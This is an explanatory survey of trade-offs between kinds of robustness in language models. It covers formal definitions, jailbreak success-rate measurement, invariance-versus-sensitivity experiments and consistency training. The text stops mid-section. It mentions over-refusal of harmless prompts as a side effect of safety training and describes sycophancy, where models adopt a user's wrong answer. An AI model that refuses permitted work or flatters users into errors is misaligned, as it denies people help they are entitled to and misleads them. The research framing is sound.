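# Trade-offs between kinds of robustness in large language models

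## What are the four kinds of robustness, and what counts as a trade-off?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People use it by typing a prompt and reading the reply. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) defines robustness as the ability to maintain "consistent performance, reliability, and adherence to intended behaviour" when inputs, contexts or data vary. It divides robustness into seven overlapping dimensions, including fairness under stress and soundness in particular tasks such as coding. The four kinds discussed here are robustness to unfamiliar data, to hostile inputs, to rewording and to accidental errors. Improving one can damage another, and researchers disagree about when and why.

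Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the term, argue that robustness always relates two things: a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. A complete claim also gives a domain (the range of changes in view) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). Write *T* for the target, *M* for the modifier, *D* for the domain and α for the tolerance. Then *T* is robust to *M* when

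$$d(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D,$$

where *d* is a distance and *do(M) = m* means that someone sets the modifier to the value *m*. On this account "the model is robust" is an unfinished sentence. The four properties differ in their modifier, and one of them differs in its target too: output consistency holds the answer steady, right or wrong, while the other three hold performance steady.

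### The four properties and their measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means keeping performance on data that differ systematically from the training data. The usual measure is the gap between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on a new domain. If a model trained on film reviews scores 90% on other film reviews and 70% on legal complaints, the gap is 20 points.

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) counts an evaluation as out-of-distribution when its domains do not overlap with the training domains, or when they look alike but differ substantially in source, task format, language or style. Such domains are hard to find for a model trained on much of the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a toy model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of stories by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. A misspelt word is out-of-distribution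 for that model but ordinary noise for a model trained on web forums, so the border between out-of-distribution text and noise depends on the training data as well as on the text.

Adversarial robustness means keeping correct or intended behaviour on inputs that someone has built to make the model fail. The attacker may want a wrong answer, or may want content that the model should refuse to write, in which case the attack goes by the name of jailbreak. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge (a person or a program) counts as successful. In the notation of Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, *P* is a harmful prompt, *P′* the attacker's altered version, *L(P′)* the model's response, and *J* equals 1 when the judge sees a success. Over *n* attacks the rate is

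$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(P'_i);\, P_i\big).$$

A lower attack success rate is better, but two such rates are often not comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is sound only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and both measure them validly. A rate based on the most harmful of many replies measures a different quantity from a rate based on single replies, even when papers use the same abbreviation for both. Chouldechova and colleagues also note that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusal. By that standard, a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Kumar and Mishra treat a high refusal rate on harmless prompts, known as over-refusal, as a possible side effect of safety training.

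Output consistency means giving equivalent answers to inputs that mean the same. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, who apply a strict version of the measure to nine models, start from a dataset *D* of questions and a set *V* of versions of each question. The model's answer to version *v* of question *i* is *m(xᵢᵛ)*. A question counts only if all its versions get equivalent answers:

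$$c_i = \mathbf{1}\big[\,m(x_i^{v}) \equiv m(x_i^{w}) \ \text{ for all } v, w \in V\,\big], \qquad \text{OutputConsistency} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} c_i .$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The measure ignores correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version is perfectly consistent. It is also strict, because a single different answer gives the whole question a score of 0. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use 24 versions, including paraphrases, changes of sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) and random strings added to the prompt. If a model had an independent 80% chance of being right on each version, it would get all 24 right with probability 0.8²⁴, about half of one percent. They therefore compare each score with a random baseline of that kind.

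Other researchers use a less strict measure, the consistency rate, which Kumar and Mishra describe as the average share of agreeing pairs among all pairs of answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers ten versions of a question and nine of the answers agree. Then 36 of the 45 pairs agree, so the consistency rate is 80%, while the strict measure is zero.

Noise resilience means maintaining performance when the input has typos, speech-recognition errors or other accidental corruption. Researchers measure it by corrupting a stated share of the text at random and reporting the drop in accuracy. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a noise level of 70% lowered Qwen models' scores from about 40 to about 27 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows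 from another, a noise level of 10% barely changed their scores.

A model's size does not reliably predict this property. In *LANTERN* (2026), typos lowered Phi-4's score on a test of reasoning over stories by 9.79%, while two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, improved slightly. A small drop can reflect either resilience or a low starting point, because a model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

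### One question in six versions

A single question can pass through all four tests.

| Version | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 35 minutes. When does it arrive? | 10:15 |
| Typos (noise resilience) | A trian leaves at 9:40 and the jorney takes 35 minutes. When does it arive? | 10:15 |
| Paraphrase (output consistency) | If a 35-minute train ride starts at 9:40, at what time does it end? | 10:15 |
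| Misleading addition (adversarial robustness) | A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 35 minutes. Yesterday's train took 50 minutes. When does today's arrive? | 10:15 |
| New domain (OOD generalisation) | Theatre 2. Anaesthesia start 0940, duration 35 min. End time? | 10:15 |
| Edit that changes the answer | A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 53 minutes. When does it arrive? | 10:33 |

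An attacker chooses the misleading addition by trying many and keeping the one that makes the model answer 10:30, whereas the typos occur by chance. The hospital log counts as a new domain only for a model that has seen few such records.

In every row down to the hospital log, the right behaviour is invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes. The last row requires sensitivity to meaning, so the output should change when an edit changes the right answer. Turning "35" into "53" swaps two neighbouring characters, just as turning "train" into "trian" does, so a model can't use the size of an edit to decide which changes to ignore. A model that learned to reply "10:15" to anything resembling this question would pass all four robustness tests but get the last row wrong.

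Most robustness scores leave that last row out. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a formal definition with separate terms for performance, consistency between the original and the altered input, and "reliability". The reliability term is the model's error on an altered input whose correct answer *Y′* differs from the original answer *Y*. If the consistency term compares the two outputs directly, it penalises the model for correctly changing its answer from 10:15 to 10:33. Anyone training on such a term has to restrict it to edits that don't change the correct answer.

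### Core and spurious features

In the train question, the departure time and the duration are core features, properties of the input that determine the right answer. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) repeats a well-known example from image recognition. A classifier appears to recognise cows perfectly, but it has learned that grass predicts "cow" because most of its training pictures show cows in pasture. It fails on cows anywhere else. The animal's shape is the core feature and the grass is the spurious one.

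Text datasets can contain spurious correlations. Kumar and Mishra note that in datasets that ask whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "no" and "never" strongly predict the label "contradiction", so a model can score well by looking for them. They say that relying on spurious correlations is a cause of poor OOD generalisation and vulnerability to attack, and that relying on superficial cues is a cause of sensitivity to wording.

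A shared cause suggests that one fix could improve several kinds of robustness, and in most of the links their survey describes, improving one kind helps another. Robustness to noise might also improve consistency. Making a model less sensitive to wording makes it less vulnerable to attacks. Better OOD generalisation reduces the risk of invented facts and may indirectly support consistency. The survey also lists two conflicts. Alignment training meant to make a model fairer might reduce its OOD generalisation, which researchers call the alignment tax, and rigidly enforced consistency could limit a model's ability to adapt to novel inputs.

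The warning about consistency appears in the caption to a diagram that Kumar and Mishra call a "conceptual visualization". They measured none of the links in the diagram, and they cite an earlier study for the alignment tax but none for this warning. The warning is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is vague, because saying that two properties conflict can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

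### Three claims that share the name "trade-off"

The strongest claim is that no model can logically have both properties, however its developers train it. Hornischer proves a result of this type. Two inputs count as similar if the distance between them, on a given measure, is below a fixed threshold. A behaviour is robust if, whenever the model shows it on one input, the model also shows it on every similar input. The proof assumes that any two inputs are connected by a chain of inputs, each similar to the next. If the model shows a robust behaviour on one input, it must also show it on the next input in the chain, and so on to the end. The model therefore shows the behaviour on every input or on none, so it cannot both be robust in this sense on every input and tell inputs apart.

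The theorem holds for any notion of similarity that links all inputs by a chain, so it applies to text as well. If strings one character apart count as similar, enough single-character edits turn any question into any other, provided that the garbled strings along the way count as inputs. A model whose answer never changed under such an edit would give the same answer to every question. For language models, Hornischer suggests using synonymy instead, which makes the result less restrictive. If only true synonyms count as similar, questions with different answers fall into separate clusters, and a model can give the same answer throughout each cluster. The problem returns if near-synonyms also count as similar, because the meaning can drift a little at each step.

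The theorem does not apply to weaker definitions of robustness. One lets every input have its own safe distance, however small, but Hornischer thinks this is too easy to satisfy, because a typical image classifier would meet it regardless of its training. Another requires only that the behaviour hold with high probability, say above 0.7, over inputs weighted by their closeness. The proof rules out perfect invariance at a fixed distance when the inputs form one connected space. It does not show that a model must lose sensitivity to meaning each time it becomes somewhat more resistant to typos.

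Most trade-offs in the research literature are claims that a training method raises one property and lowers another, based on comparing the same model before and after training. Kumar and Mishra report that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to make it fail, often raises accuracy under attack but lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) describes a method that corrects the shifts inside a model caused by random changes to a prompt that don't affect its meaning. The paper lists a trade-off between performance on clean and perturbed inputs among its limitations, but adds that more sophisticated methods might improve the Pareto frontier, the set of best attainable combinations. The same is true of any claim of this kind, because it concerns a particular method and somebody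 may find a better one.

A trade-off is also specific to a model, since the same method can improve one kind of robustness at the expense of another in one model and improve both in a second. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested a technique that involves no training and instead prompts the model to inspect an input for tampering, clean it up and then check its own answer. On Llama2-13b, accuracy on PromptRobust, a benchmark of adversarially altered prompts, fell from 77.4% to 58.3%, while accuracy on product reviews, which served as unfamiliar data, rose from 75.7% to 80.5%. On Mixtral-8x7b, the same technique raised accuracy on PromptRobust from 80.2% to 85.5% and on product reviews from 80.7% to 84.7%.

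A statistical trade-off is a pattern across models in which those strong in one property tend to be weak in the other. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between adversarial and OOD robustness and found a neutral slope for Llama2-7b, a negative one for Llama2-13b and a positive one for Mixtral. These slopes are weak evidence because each is based on only three or four prompting strategies tried on one model, scored on two benchmarks for each property. Yang and colleagues trace the negative slope largely to one bad result on PromptRobust and call their conclusion "not definite". The slopes also compare strategies within a model, which is closer to the claim about methods than to a claim about models.

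Across models, by contrast, the untreated scores for adversarial and out-of-domain robustness mostly rise together. From Llama2-7b to Llama2-13b to Mixtral, accuracy rises at each step on PromptRobust and on both unfamiliar domains, product reviews and medical diagnosis. On the other adversarial benchmark, AdvGLUE++, it rises from 44.1% to 50.0% and then stays about level at 49.6%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model with better untreated scores can be better at both kinds of robustness, even when a particular technique raises one at the other's expense.

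## Why can a model that ignores small changes miss the ones that matter?

Training a model to ignore every edit as small as swapping two characters also trains it to ignore some edits that matter, such as changing "35" to "53" in the train question. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) formalized this point in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and tested it on image classifiers, which robustness research usually studied at the time.

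They separate two ways to fail. A classifier is oversensitive if its output changes when the true label hasn't, and excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the true label has changed. The true label is the one that an "oracle" would assign, which in practice means a group of people. Let *f* be the classifier, *O* the oracle, *x* an input that *f* labels correctly, and *x′* an altered version no further than ε from *x*. Then

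$$\begin{aligned}\text{oversensitivity:}\quad & f(x') \ne f(x) \ \text{ although } \ O(x') = O(x),\\ \text{excessive invariance:}\quad & f(x') = f(x) \ \text{ although } \ O(x') \ne O(x).\end{aligned}$$

Standard adversarial training targets only oversensitivity. It penalises any change in output when the input changes by at most ε, because it assumes that such a small change can't alter the true label. Where that assumption is false, it penalises the model for correctly changing its output.

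Suppose the nearest input with a different true label from *x* is at distance *r*, and some input with the same true label as *x* is further away. Pixel distances allow this. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the pixels by exactly the same distance as adding noise that people can't see. If the developer sets ε below *r*, the model may still fail on the harmless but more distant input. If the developer sets ε above *r*, a model that meets the target must give the input with the different label the same answer as *x*, which is wrong. No value of ε rules out both errors, because the input with the different label is closer to *x* than the harmless one.

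### The experiments on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained models to resist large pixel changes. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest image of a different digit and changed the original to look more like it, within a fixed limit. They also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic method changed people's label for 37% of the images and hand editing changed it for 88%.

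One of the tested models came with a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of that size. On the automatically altered images, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that people no longer saw as the original digit.

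On images where changing a few pixels had altered the human label, an undefended network's output matched the new human label 80% of the time, compared with between 27% and 58% for five defended models.

Choosing a smaller ε did not prevent excessive invariance in the experiments, although the formal argument predicts it only when ε is larger than *r*. Even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 missed more label-changing edits than the undefended network did. Training with a limit of 0.2 also made models worse on images changed by 0.3 or more. The invariance spread beyond the range of changes the models were trained to resist, and the geometry alone doesn't explain why.

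### Features that survive too much

These models scored 99% on ordinary test images, which is puzzling if they ignore changes that turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with "overly robust" features, spurious features that persist through large changes to the input. They prove that such features can mislead a classifier in a small artificial task.

Each input has a hidden label *z*, equal to +1 or −1. The feature *x*₁ is *z*/2, and the oracle labels the input by the sign of *x*₁. The feature *x*₂ equals *z* with probability (1 + 1/*k*)/2 and −*z* otherwise. In the real world *k* is large, say 100, so *x*₂ matches the label 50.5% of the time and is almost useless as a predictor. People who build datasets tend to remove odd cases, which can strengthen accidental correlations. Setting *k* = 1 + α, with α small, represents this cleaning. At α = 0.1, *x*₂ matches the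 label about 95% of the time.

Now take the classifier that looks only at the sign of *x*₂. Leaving aside a small share of mislabelled examples, the result is that

$$\text{accuracy on the dataset under changes of up to } 0.99 \;>\; 1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \text{agreement with the oracle under those changes} = 0.$$

If *x*₁ is 0.5, an attacker who subtracts 0.99 makes it −0.49, which reverses the true label. If *x*₂ is 1, the same subtraction leaves 0.01, which is still positive, so a classifier that uses *x*₂ gives the same output. The usual robustness score compares the output with the old label, so it counts this as a success. A classifier that correctly used *x*₁ would change its output to match the new true label, and the score would count that as a failure. Training for robustness at this distance therefore favours the spurious feature, *x*₂, over the core one, *x*₁.

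Tramèr and colleagues suspect that MNIST has features of this kind. The number of bright pixels presumably has little to do with whether a handwritten figure is an 8, but in the dataset it predicts an 8 fairly well, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel. Developers can break such a correlation by varying the feature at random during training, but only if they already know it is irrelevant. Randomly rotating and shifting the digits brought models closer to human labels, though models trained with large limits still did worse than the undefended network.

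### "Pay 100" and "Pay 1000"

In text, two inputs are enough to create the conflict, whereas Hornischer's theorem needed a chain of similar inputs across the whole space. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, so "Pay 100" and "Pay 1000" are at distance 1. Suppose that a bank's model is guaranteed to keep the same output when one character of its input is inserted, deleted or replaced. It must then give the same output for both instructions. Since the two instructions are for different payments, the model must be wrong on at least one of them, however it was trained.

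Narrowing the guarantee to zero characters removes the error but also the protection against typos. Widening it makes the error worse, because a limit large enough to include a rewording also includes changes in meaning. "Pay one hundred" means the same as "Pay 100" but is 11 edits away, while "Pay 999999" is only six edits away.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents text classifiers with provable guarantees of this type. On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the method verified that the classifier's answer would stay correct under any single-character edit for 38.80% of articles, and under any two edits for 13.93%. The guarantee is mostly harmless there, because changing one character seldom turns a sports report into a business report. How many edits a model can safely ignore depends on the task, and ignoring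 them would be much riskier in a payment system. The guarantees also apply only to individual inputs, so a model can be provably stable on many articles and still be unstable on others.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same conflict in trained language models. They used BERT and RoBERTa, small models that predate today's chatbots, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. During training they replaced random words with near-synonyms using SAFER, a method meant to give provable stability. They then attacked the models with synonyms, which should leave the answer unchanged, and with antonyms, which should usually change it. For BERT, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 37% to 11%, but the share of antonym swaps that the model missed rose from 57% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the first figure fell from 31% to 10% and the second rose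 from 56% to 67%. Accuracy on ordinary sentences barely changed for BERT and fell by about a point and a half for RoBERTa, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have seen little of the damage.

The size of the trade-off depended on the method. A milder form of adversarial training cut BERT's synonym failure rate to 22% without changing its antonym failure rate. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, SAFER caused no significant trade-off on this task, though it did on a set of paired questions. They also designed a training method that pulls synonym versions together and pushes antonym versions apart. It reduced both of BERT's failure rates below those of normal training, to 26% for synonyms and 34% for antonyms. Part of the trade-off in these models therefore comes from training on only one kind of edit.

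### What would a measure of meaning need?

All these failures come from measuring closeness by form, in pixels, characters or word lists, when the right answer depends on meaning. A suitable distance *d* would have to place every input with the same right answer closer than every input with a different one:

$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever } O(x_1) = O(x) \text{ and } O(x_2) \ne O(x).$$

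Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that perfectly measures meaning is as hard as solving the task itself. With such a distance, a developer could store one example of each possible answer and always classify new inputs correctly by giving each one the answer of its nearest example. Conversely, a developer who had a perfect classifier could define the distance as 0 between inputs with the same answer and 1 between all others. So a developer can't first obtain a perfect measure of meaning and then use it to train the model.

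The usual way to measure whether two texts have similar meanings is to compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings are poor at capturing numerical details, such as the difference between "Pay 100" and "Pay 1000". *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on retrieving text according to its numerical details. Their average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5, and they did no better than guessing on four-digit integers. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), the similarity that 19 of 24 models assigned to pairs of numbers tracked the numbers' spelling more closely than their size. Negation may also be a problem. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), which compares extracts from medical reports, warns that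 "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" may get a high similarity score.

Models' internal representations may provide better measures. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) looks for patterns in these representations that respond to changes in meaning but not in wording. One test edit changes a request about cats' hunting behaviour into one about their sleeping behaviour. On average, the patterns separated edits that changed meaning from paraphrases of similar size, but they did so less well when the edit swapped one entity for another.

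An edit matters if it changes the right answer to the question at hand, and some edits change a text's meaning without doing that. Chen and colleagues give the sentence "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", from which it follows that the speaker recommends outdoor activities. Changing "great" to "bad" alters the meaning, but the speaker still recommends going out. *Brittlebench* (2026) adopts this standard, counting an edit as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information needed to reach it. Applying the rule doesn't require a measure of distance between texts, but somebody has to judge each edit.

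### Small edits to programming problems

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested how current models treat the two kinds of edit. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and altered each in up to ten cumulative steps. Six models wrote 11,853 programs. Three were ordinary models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

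Ismailov and Asanova used three types of edit. Progressive deletion removed a tenth of the words at each step. Jargon inflation replaced a common word with an obscure technical one. A lexical flip replaced a word to reverse or alter the task, for example "max" with "min". They ran each type both with the original function name and with a neutral placeholder. They then ran every program on the tests for the *original* problem, so a pass means that the model solved the unedited problem.

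| Edit | Passed original tests, name visible | Passed original tests, name masked |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon inflation | 56% | 46% |
| Lexical flip | 46% | 34% |

Ismailov and Asanova's most striking figure, 85%, is for prompts that had lost 90% of their text. A function name such as "countSegments" was apparently enough for the models to recall a familiar exercise. After a lexical flip, 54% of programs failed the original tests, and Ismailov and Asanova count these as having adapted to the new task. The other 46% solved the old task. Reasoning models returned to the original solution 4 percentage points more often than ordinary models under jargon, and about equally often after flips.

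The design limits what can be concluded from these numbers. A program that fails the old tests may be a correct solution to the new problem, or it may be broken. The models failed 8–15% of the unaltered problems, so some of the "adapted" programs are probably ordinary failures. Passing the old tests is not always a mistake either. In one problem, the task is to count the unbroken runs of non-space characters in a string, and the edits changed "characters" to "glyphs", "graphemes" and finally "morphemes". All the models kept splitting the text at spaces, which is a sensible reading of at least the first two.

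The deletion result also has problems. Ismailov and Asanova describe each step as removing 10% of the *remaining* words, which would leave about 35% of the text after ten steps, not 10%. They also give 85% as both the average over the whole series of deletions and the average at its end. Because of cost, they ran the reasoning models only with masked names, so the 85% comes from three models, as do the other figures in the middle column. Deletion also isn't clearly harmless, since by the *Brittlebench* standard an edit that removes needed information doesn't preserve meaning. Models would often do better to ask for the missing details, but the instructions required code.

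Later work avoids the main weakness by grading answers to the altered question. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a detail in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants showed the reverse pattern, answering 50.5% of the real riddles correctly and 80.5% of the altered ones. Models were more likely to solve a riddle if they could recite it from its opening words, but less likely to solve its altered version. This suggests that memory is the cause, which would make this a kind of invariance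 that no one deliberately trained for.

None of the nine models used extended reasoning, which might have helped. But *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found that Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3, both reasoning models, fell back on familiar solutions when given subtly changed versions of well-known puzzles. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) made hard alterations to 279 competition-level mathematics problems. Every model it tested lost accuracy, and many errors came from applying the old technique where it no longer worked.

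### A shifted threshold or better discrimination?

Suppose that developers train a model to be steadier and it then changes its answer less often after irrelevant edits. It may have learned to tell relevant edits from irrelevant ones, or it may have become less responsive to edits of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. Call the share of relevant edits after which the model changes its answer the hit rate *H*, and the share of irrelevant edits after which it does so the false-alarm rate *F*. With *z* as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

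$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

The index *d′* measures discrimination, and *c* measures the threshold. A positive *c* means that the model is biased toward keeping its answer. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference.

| Model | Changes after relevant edits | Changes after irrelevant edits | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
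| After training, version A | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| After training, version B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

For the first row, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.6) is 0.25, a difference of 0.59. For version A the values are −0.25 and −0.84, which gives the same difference. Version A has therefore become less responsive without getting better at telling edits apart, whereas version B has got better at it. A test with only irrelevant edits can't distinguish the two versions, because both raise the share of steady answers from 40% to 80%.

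The same calculation casts doubt on Ismailov and Asanova's claim in *Small Edits, Big Consequences* that hiding the function name makes models more willing to adapt when the task changes. If every failure on the original tests counts as a change of answer, and deletion counts as the irrelevant edit, hiding the name raises the hit rate from 54% to 66% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 15% to 35%. *d′* falls from about 1.14 to 0.80, and *c* falls from 0.47 to about zero. This estimate is rough, because deletion is a poor example of an irrelevant edit and the masked flips include reasoning models. Still, the pass rates suggest that hiding the name lowers the models' threshold for changing their answers more than it makes them read the task more closely.

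*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this analysis to the related decision of whether a situation calls for a tool. On an existing benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini discriminated about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but their thresholds differed. Gemma's was high, so it rarely called the tool even when it should have. Phi's was low, so it called the tool on most examples, including many where it should not have.

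Dong and colleagues then built a test where changing the described situation reverses the answer. A humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room and a bad one for a dangerously wet room, so knowing what a humidifier does isn't enough. They fitted discrimination and threshold for 44 open models. Within a model family, discrimination mostly rose with size. Size did not determine the threshold, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of neutral.

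Adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations moved the threshold by itself, making the model readier to act with no significant change in discrimination. This raised accuracy for models that had been too reluctant and lowered it for those that had been too ready. Training on correct answers raised discrimination and also shifted the threshold. These results don't concern prompt edits as such, but they show that an intervention can change how readily a language model responds without improving its judgement of when to respond. Consistency training, which rewards a model for holding its answer steady, raises the same question of whether it improves judgement or only shifts the threshold.

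Calculating *d′* from a single pair of rates assumes that the model's internal evidence is equally spread out for relevant and irrelevant cases. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this assumption on trivia questions, using a plot whose slope should be 1 if the spreads are equal. The slopes were 0.52–0.63 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.78 for a base model. When the spreads are unequal, *d′* can change even if only the threshold has moved, so a small difference in *d′* is weak evidence that one model separates relevant from irrelevant cases better than another. Measuring the rates at several thresholds would give a safer comparison.

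### Tests with both kinds of edit

A test that can detect these differences needs both harmless edits and edits that change the meaning. Benchmark designers call the first part invariance and the second equivariance. To test invariance, they add common misspellings or change capital letters, and may score a model on its worst result across the versions. To test equivariance, they use contrast sets, which are existing test items that people have edited slightly to change the right answer.

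*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of tests based on the European Union's AI Act, covers both harmless and meaning-changing edits. It measures how much accuracy a model loses when harmless edits alter questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It also has contrast sets for BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and for IMDB film reviews, where the edit reverses the reviewer's opinion. Because these tests use different datasets, nobody can combine their results into a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for the same material. The datasets differ because a program can add typos to any text, but a meaning-changing edit needs a new right answer, and contrast sets exist for only a few datasets.

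The new answer is easier to find in code and formal logic. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) uses seven types of code edit. Each type has a version that preserves what the program does and a version that breaks it, and running the program on test cases confirms a break. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, edit logic puzzles and use a solver to check whether the answer has changed. For example, turning "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" into "to the left of" changes the solution of some puzzles but not others.

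Their results also show why averages can mislead. On a set of first-order logic problems, Gemma 3 27B scored 81% before any edit and 82% after one or two edits that didn't change the correct answer. Individual answers kept switching between right and wrong, but the switches cancelled out in the average.

Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, used the same image captions to test whether models ignore paraphrases and detect changes in meaning. The nine models score how well a caption fits an image. Lee took 40,000 photographs with five human captions each, and made paraphrases ("a photo of …") and flips, which changed an object, a colour or a number. The invariance error is the average change in the score after a paraphrase, so lower is better. The positive rate is the share of flips for which the true caption scores higher than the false one, and guessing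 would give 0.5.

| Model | Invariance error | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.896 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.908 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.866 |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.649 |
| SigLIP base (224) | 0.055 | 0.474 |

There is no trade-off across these models. Those that were steadiest under paraphrase were also among the best at rejecting false captions, and SigLIP base did badly on both. Lee suggests that the training objective is responsible, because CLIP-style training scores the captions for an image against one another, while SigLIP's scores each pair separately. The comparison can't establish that, since the models also differ in their data and training recipes, but it does show that a model can be steady under paraphrase without ignoring content.

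Numbers were again difficult, with CLIP ViT-B/16 scoring the true caption above the flipped one for only 66% of number flips, compared with about 95% of object flips. When Lee paraphrased a caption and then flipped it, the model's overall positive rate fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Every flip replaced a single word using short fixed lists, so the study does not cover negation or changes in how objects relate to each other.

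## What is lost when a model is trained to answer consistently?

Someone who asks the train question might add "I think it arrives at 10:30", which makes many language models more likely to answer 10:30. Such a remark is a cue, meaning text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt a user's view even when that view is wrong. One remedy is consistency training, in which developers train the model to behave the same with and without the cue. But a model that has learned to ignore such remarks will also ignore a user who correctly writes "I think it arrives at 10:15".

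Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express the general idea as a single objective. Take two related prompts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the model's answers. Training looks for the weights θ that achieve

$$\max_{\theta}\Big[\,\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]\Big].$$

Here 𝓛 is performance on individual prompts, φ scores how well the two answers fit together, and λ is the weight on that score. In the simplest case φ is 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they don't.

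The case for training a model to answer consistently is that ordinary training judges one answer at a time, which hides some failures. A sycophantic reply can look reasonable until someone compares it with the model's reply to the same question without the user's opinion. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Pres and colleagues also argue that judging whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a good one.

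However, a model that ignores every cue always gets the best possible agreement score, without having to distinguish right cues from wrong ones. Suppose that performance counts 1 for a right answer to the prompt with the cue and 0 for a wrong one. If the model would be right by itself and the cue is wrong, keeping its answer is best for both terms. If the model would be wrong by itself and the cue is right, adopting the cue raises the performance term by 1 but lowers the agreement term by λ, so keeping the wrong answer scores higher whenever λ is above 1.

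### Four ways to enforce agreement

Four methods apply this idea at different points in the model. Below, *x* is the clean prompt, *x̃* is the same prompt with a cue, and θ₀ stands for the model's weights before training.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, matches output tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model writes. The developer records the model's answer *y* to the clean prompt, then trains the model to write the same answer to the prompt with the cue:

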